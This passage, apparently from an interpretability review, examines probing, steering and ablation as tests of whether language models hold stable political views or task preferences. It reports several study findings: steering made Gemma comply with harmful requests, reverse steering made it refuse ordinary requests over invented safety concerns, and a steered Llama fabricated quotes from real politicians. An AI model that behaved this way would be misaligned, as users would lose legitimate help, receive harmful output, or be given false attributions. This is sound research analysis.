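where z is the inverse of Φ. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and a negative d′ means that the ranking tends to be the wrong way round. For the answers, the ranking came from how strongly the model favoured "AI" over "human" as the next word.

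The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers often had a d′ close to 0 or below it. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average, although results varied a lot between models and types of text. Some models had a negative d′ because they treated typical features of human writing as signs of AI. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain a negative d′, because it would shift the scores of all texts equally.

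Classifiers based on word counts predicted authorship as well as the probes did, so the activations may have contained little more information about authorship than the words themselves. This result is too weak to support the claim that the model knows who wrote the text.

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The highest possible d′ in this test was 4.54.

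| | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The truth was perfectly decodable in all four base models, but two of them answered badly until post-training largely or completely corrected their answers. The instruction data for those two models contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but a search found none to judge authorship.

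To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the labelled judgments raised the d′ of the model's answers from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper articles, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages, where different features distinguish AI from human writing. The results of probes on the text's tokens barely changed. Laubrock also swapped activations between base and post-trained models. From the middle layers onwards, the difference in their answers came mainly from the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its reply. In earlier layers, the representation of the text sometimes also contributed.

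A political questionnaire could be misleading for the same reason. If post-training teaches a model to give balanced answers to political questions, its questionnaire score may move to the centre while a probe on the text of the propositions gives the same reading as before. The unchanged reading wouldn't establish the model's true opinion, because the probe might only detect which side usually endorses each proposition.

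### How close current models come

A stable outlook requires a model to rank options in the same order when the wording, language or answer format changes, but not to give identical answers every time. Improving an option should never make it less attractive to the model. The model's opinions on some issues should predict its opinions on others. Its advice, free-text arguments and forced choices should support the same position, and the model should return to that position after a role-play ends.

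Capable models meet part of this standard. Their broad preferences are orderly, their questionnaire answers lean consistently in one direction, and their judgments about well-defined facts predict their decisions. They do less well on small differences between options, especially on contested subjects. This pattern fits a general leaning better than a detailed worldview. The newest models may do better than these results suggest, because several of the tests used small or older models. The requirement that opinions on one issue predict opinions on another has been tested least, although it best distinguishes a worldview from a list of separate attitudes.

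A direct test would predict each model's answers on half of a large set of issues from its answers on the other half, averaged over many prompts. The researcher would check whether adding a probe on the text of each proposition improves the prediction, and whether the improvement remains after controlling for a classifier that uses only the words. Laubrock made this last check for authorship. After fine-tuning on correct news labels, the model's answers to individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with a news probe from the base model, and at 0.63 after controlling for word counts. A similar result for political propositions would link a model's answers to its internal representation much more closely than two matching averages could.

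## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's scores can predict a model's answers even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, because that information may only correlate with whatever produces the answers. Researchers use ablation and steering to test whether the model uses the information, but both methods can give misleading results.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the classic removal test to find out whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. The researchers trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the directions it used from BERT's activations. They repeated these steps with a new probe each time, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until no linear probe did more than one point better than always giving the most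 common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

Removing hundreds of directions could damage the model regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
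|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. In a second test, they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training. Removing the phrase-start information then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so the information may matter slightly there. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six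 is a small sample.

Removal can also delete more than the target property. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, INLP removed 738 of the 768 available directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions instead also lowered it to 12.3%, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the model uses grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that INLP makes random changes to activations besides removing its target. Two newer methods were more precise. Mean projection removes only the differences between the class averages, and LEACE makes the smallest change that stops every linear probe from beating a constant guess.

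### Steering, ablation and their controls

For a direction v of length 1 and an activation h, the formulas are

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

where α sets the strength and the sign of the push. Ablation makes the score along v zero, which isn't always neutral. Suppose that left-wing texts score around 4 on a political direction and right-wing ones around 8. A score of zero is then further left than any ordinary text. Setting every score to the average, 6, would remove the difference between left and right without pushing the model to one side:

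h′ = h − (h·v − 6)v

A steering experiment needs random directions of the same length for comparison, preferably many. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the share of story events classed as social by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The probe's direction had much larger effects, 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. But a researcher who tested a weaker direction only against an unsteered model could have mistaken a general disturbance for an effect specific to that direction.

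Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used two further controls in four models. One was a direction computed from the same examples with shuffled labels. The other was a direction that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real direction did. The second control matters because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. The real directions, for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, did substantially better than all the controls.

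Strong steering can also damage a model's other abilities or make its text incoherent. Raj chose each steering strength to change the target behaviour as much as possible without lowering scores on three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. With a one-point limit, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 72.7% with a three-point limit. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, or changed multiple-choice answers without having the same effect on free text.

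A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will steer. Yao and colleagues give one reason, arguing that reading and steering vectors are different kinds of object. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). Yet erasing the decoded information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, apparently because it was entangled with information the model needed for the task.

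A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) steered models with vectors that make them perform a given task. The steering worked even in some cases where applying the model's own output step to its intermediate activations did not reveal the right answer at any layer. A non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of ten such cases. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

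### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

*The Amplifying Mirror*, by the political scientist Wendy Tam, applies both interventions to party politics. Tam used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to process 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. The model correctly identified the party of a tweet's author 64.4% of the time when asked directly. A logistic-regression probe on the last token at layer 18 separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation.

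Tam takes this gap as evidence that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. But accuracy and AUC measure different things, as Tam acknowledges. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both parties, an AUC of 0.945 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%, so the gap is closer to 23 points than 30. The probe was also trained on a large set of labelled tweets, while the model got no examples.

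A classifier trained on the words of the same tweets would be a fairer comparison, but Tam doesn't report one. The probe's low AUC in the first five layers (0.53–0.70) doesn't show how well such a classifier would do, because in those layers the last token has collected little information from the rest of the tweet.

The training and test sets probably both included tweets by the same politicians. Tam used five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each politician's tweets in the same fold. If the dataset covers about 500 politicians and the folds were random, each politician had on average about 305 tweets in the training set and 76 in the test set. The probe could then have relied partly on features that identify individual politicians, so its score of 0.935 may not hold for politicians who weren't in the training set.

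The difference between the party averages reached an AUC of only 0.715. The probe's single direction reached 0.945, so the lower score doesn't support Tam's conclusion that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. The difference between the averages may have done worse because it ignores how the activations vary within each party. A sparse autoencoder gives better evidence that the direction combines several narrower features. One feature responded to voting rights, and another to conservative complaints about taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship. For each feature, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from a single party.

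Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 openings on contested issues. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage. When steered right, it produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, and a predicted tax increase of 20–30%. Tam found no source for this statement or for many similar ones, including some attributed to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. The people were real and mostly belonged to the expected political camp, but the model had made up their statements.

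The printed examples don't all move in the expected direction. The model still opposed repealing Obamacare when steered to the right, and when steered to the left it said Obama had called enlarging the Supreme Court a "grave threat", which is closer to the usual conservative position. Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 completions changed as predicted, or include a random-direction control. The pushes were also large, at 15–30% of the activation's length.

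Among prompts without explicit political content, steering changed completions about the American Dream and good places to live, but not those about cars or home energy. A general disturbance would probably have affected all of them, so the direction likely has a specifically partisan effect. These results don't show how large or consistent that effect is.

Ablation had uneven results. Without the partisan component, the model gave a neutral biography of Bernie Sanders, but it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and criticised the repeal of Obamacare. Tam offers three possible explanations: the model's lean may be spread throughout its weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may restore what ablation removed at layer 18. The published examples leave out the model's unsteered completions, so readers can't tell how much ablation changed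 the output.

Tam's steering experiments show that pushing activations along a direction learned from politicians' tweets can change what a model writes about politics. They don't vary the user, so they don't test Tam's broader conclusion that language models reflect their users' politics.

### Political tasks that respond differently

A direction that controls one political behaviour may have little influence on another. In 2025, Zhang found that ideological directions affected how models judged political bias more reliably than how they voted in simulated elections. The Zhang thesis gives results for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, using the formula

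x′ = x + ασθ

where x is the output of one attention head, θ is the direction of a probe trained on DW-NOMINATE scores, and σ is the usual spread of the head's activations.

In the first task, the models judged whether each of 240 invented statements by politicians leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it label more statements conservative, much as centrist views may look conservative to someone on the far left. With 32 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and the average label was −0.97 in Llama-2 and −0.99 in Qwen-2.5. In Llama-3.1, it was −0.55 with 32 heads but 0.94 with 64. Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 represents its own ideology and perceived bias along the same direction, but this doesn't explain why the sign depends on the number of heads. Each correlation is based on only a few steering strengths and measures how steadily the labels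 changed with steering, not how much.

In the second task, the models answered as a liberal or a conservative and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden at every steering strength. The conservative persona shifted slightly to the right in two models, but in Llama-2, steering to the right made a vote for Biden more likely. Zhang suggests that votes may depend on separate information about the candidates, that the persona prompt may leave steering little room to have an effect, or that post-training may favour Biden. Repeating the test without a persona would help distinguish the second explanation from the others.

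The third task was to rewrite statements neutrally. Steering to the left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression", while the strongest steering to the right soon made the text incoherent. In the voting task, Zhang used weaker steering because strong steering often produced unreadable answers. Strong steering to the left and strong steering to the right may therefore differ in how much they damage the model, as well as in their political effect.

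### A direction for what the model prefers

The most thorough case so far concerns preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call an evaluative representation, one that tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, the model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive.

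Gilg and colleagues repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let the model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They used these choices to fit a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and trained a ridge regression to predict it from the activation at the end of the task prompt. They call the regression's weights the preference vector. As a baseline, they trained another regression on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents a task's content but not the tested model's reaction to it. The probes for both models beat this baseline, by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

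| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities, new topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in choice probability under steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The probe's readings also followed changes in the model's preferences. In one test, a ten-sentence biography preceded the tasks, and its versions differed in only one sentence, such as whether the person loved or hated a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence had the largest shift in score among the 50 tasks.

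A stronger test used an "evil" persona that enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote replies that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. Normally, Gemma's harmful conversations scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so content alone does not easily explain the reversal.

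However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the difference shrank without changing sign. The text encoder's readings did reverse on true and false statements when the model was prompted to lie, so it can pick up some effects of a persona. On political statements, Qwen's readings reversed between a Democrat and a Republican persona, while Gemma's effect was lopsided.

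Gilg and colleagues tested steering by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, this varied the probability of choosing the first task between about 1% and about 99%, depending on the sign. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The maximum steering strength was only 6% of the average activation's length. They chose that limit after seeing the results, based partly on a coherence check in which about 10% of outputs were incoherent at a strength of 10%.

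The direction affects more than choices between tasks. When Gilg and colleagues steered every token, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Steering the opposite way made it refuse some ordinary requests because of made-up safety concerns. These effects are consistent with the direction representing a general sense of what is worth doing, but they also make it harder to conclude that it represents only preference.

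In Qwen, the same kind of steering barely changed choices, although the probe was more accurate. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but raising the steering strength to as much as 33 times Gemma's limit didn't help. The preference vector predicts choices well in both models, but the evidence that it can control them comes only from Gemma.

### Preferences across seven personas

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the direction was specific to the default Assistant or shared by Gemma's characters more generally. They compared the Assistant with six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims to have experiences, and the evil persona.

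The Assistant's probe predicted every other persona's choices better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which could not happen if the probe read only the Assistant's preferences. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's utilities, but 0.243 with the scores from the Assistant's probe. This shows some shared structure, though the scores account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The same pattern held in all 42 combinations of one persona's probe applied to another persona.

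Steering along the Assistant's direction also worked for every prompted persona, moving the average choice probability from about 5% to 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which rules out the explanation that the direction only increases obedience to the persona prompt.

Gilg and colleagues did not find one set of preferences underlying all the personas. When they applied a probe trained on one prompted persona to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's utilities but only 0.43 with the second's. The remaining errors leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences than the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's close behind. If the Assistant's preferences underlay every persona, the errors should have leaned most strongly towards them.

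Personas created by training gave mixed results. A probe trained on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the similarity of their utilities would suggest. But probes barely transferred between the default Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Gemma's prompted characters seem to share part of a mechanism for evaluating tasks while valuing different things.

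### Steering through pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the model never uses on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. To patch along a direction v from run A into run B, the researcher computes

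h′_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Their toy network passes a number x through three hidden units, which take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit's value plus the third's, so it equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero in normal use, so only the third carries x to the output.

Next, we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which involves only the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit supplied the difference between the runs, and the patch used it to switch on the second unit, which is normally inactive, so the patch only appears to show that v carries x.

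Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same removal had much less effect on a direction in the residual stream, where the reduction fell from 140.7% to 127.5%.

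In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, the third unit is supposed to be the genuine carrier of x, but part of its direction has no effect on the output, and patching along the remainder changes the output from 1 only to 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because the patch changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the final answer, since several components usually contribute to it.

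The dispute is partly about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard the unexpected pathways as facts about the network, not illusions. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do. But a claim about a worldview depends on what the network does when nobody intervenes, and a normally inactive pathway can't explain that.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching everything changes the output by 4, but a search for the most effective direction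 would find one that changes it by about 8.3. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the model's verdict on film reviews moved the verdict three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

This comparison would detect the GPT-2 case but not the patch in the toy network, because that patch has exactly the same effect as patching everything. It is most useful for directions trained to change the output. Tam and Gilg and colleagues trained their probes only to predict labels, so this kind of inflation is less of a worry, but it could still arise if they chose the layer or strength that steered the model best.

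Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues found this with three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. An intervention that combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such activations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can trigger pathways that are otherwise unused. A researcher steering a model's politics should therefore check that the steered scores stay within the range found on real political text, and that even small pushes have an effect.

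### When removal changes nothing

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because removing a direction that a model normally uses may not change its behavior. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions left only 75–96% unchanged.

They suggest that the information behind the choices is spread over many directions. Their probing results support this. After they removed the preference vector, new probes could still predict utilities on similar tasks almost as well, but no longer worked on new topics. They also mention that a single direction may be too small a part of the activation to matter, but random single directions did change some choices, possibly because they overlap more with a large component common to all activations, so setting their scores to zero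 does more damage. Setting the scores to their average instead would test this.

Later parts of a model can also compensate for an ablated part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes attention heads that become more important when researchers disable others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied from text to text. An ablation can therefore show too small an effect, or none, even if the model was using the ablated part.

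Patching whole activations avoids some of these problems. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations at the end of that prompt into the original run. Patching all layers reversed 57% of its choices, and patching a single layer between 28 and 34 also reversed more than half. From layer 35 onwards, patching a single layer had almost no effect. Probes could still read the preference in those layers, but the model no longer used it at that position, much as with phrase boundaries in BERT.

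The same approach could test a political direction. A researcher would run a model on matched pairs of prompts, one that leads it to support a policy and one that leads it to oppose it, and copy activations from one run to the other at different layers and positions. At those where copying the full activation reverses the answer, the researcher could copy only the component along the left–right direction, and then everything except that component. If copying the component alone reproduces most of the effect and copying the rest reproduces very little, the answer probably depends on that direction. If both reverse the answer, the model can also produce it without that direction. The prompts would need to cover many policies, since a direction that controls only opinions on healthcare is not evidence of a general political outlook.
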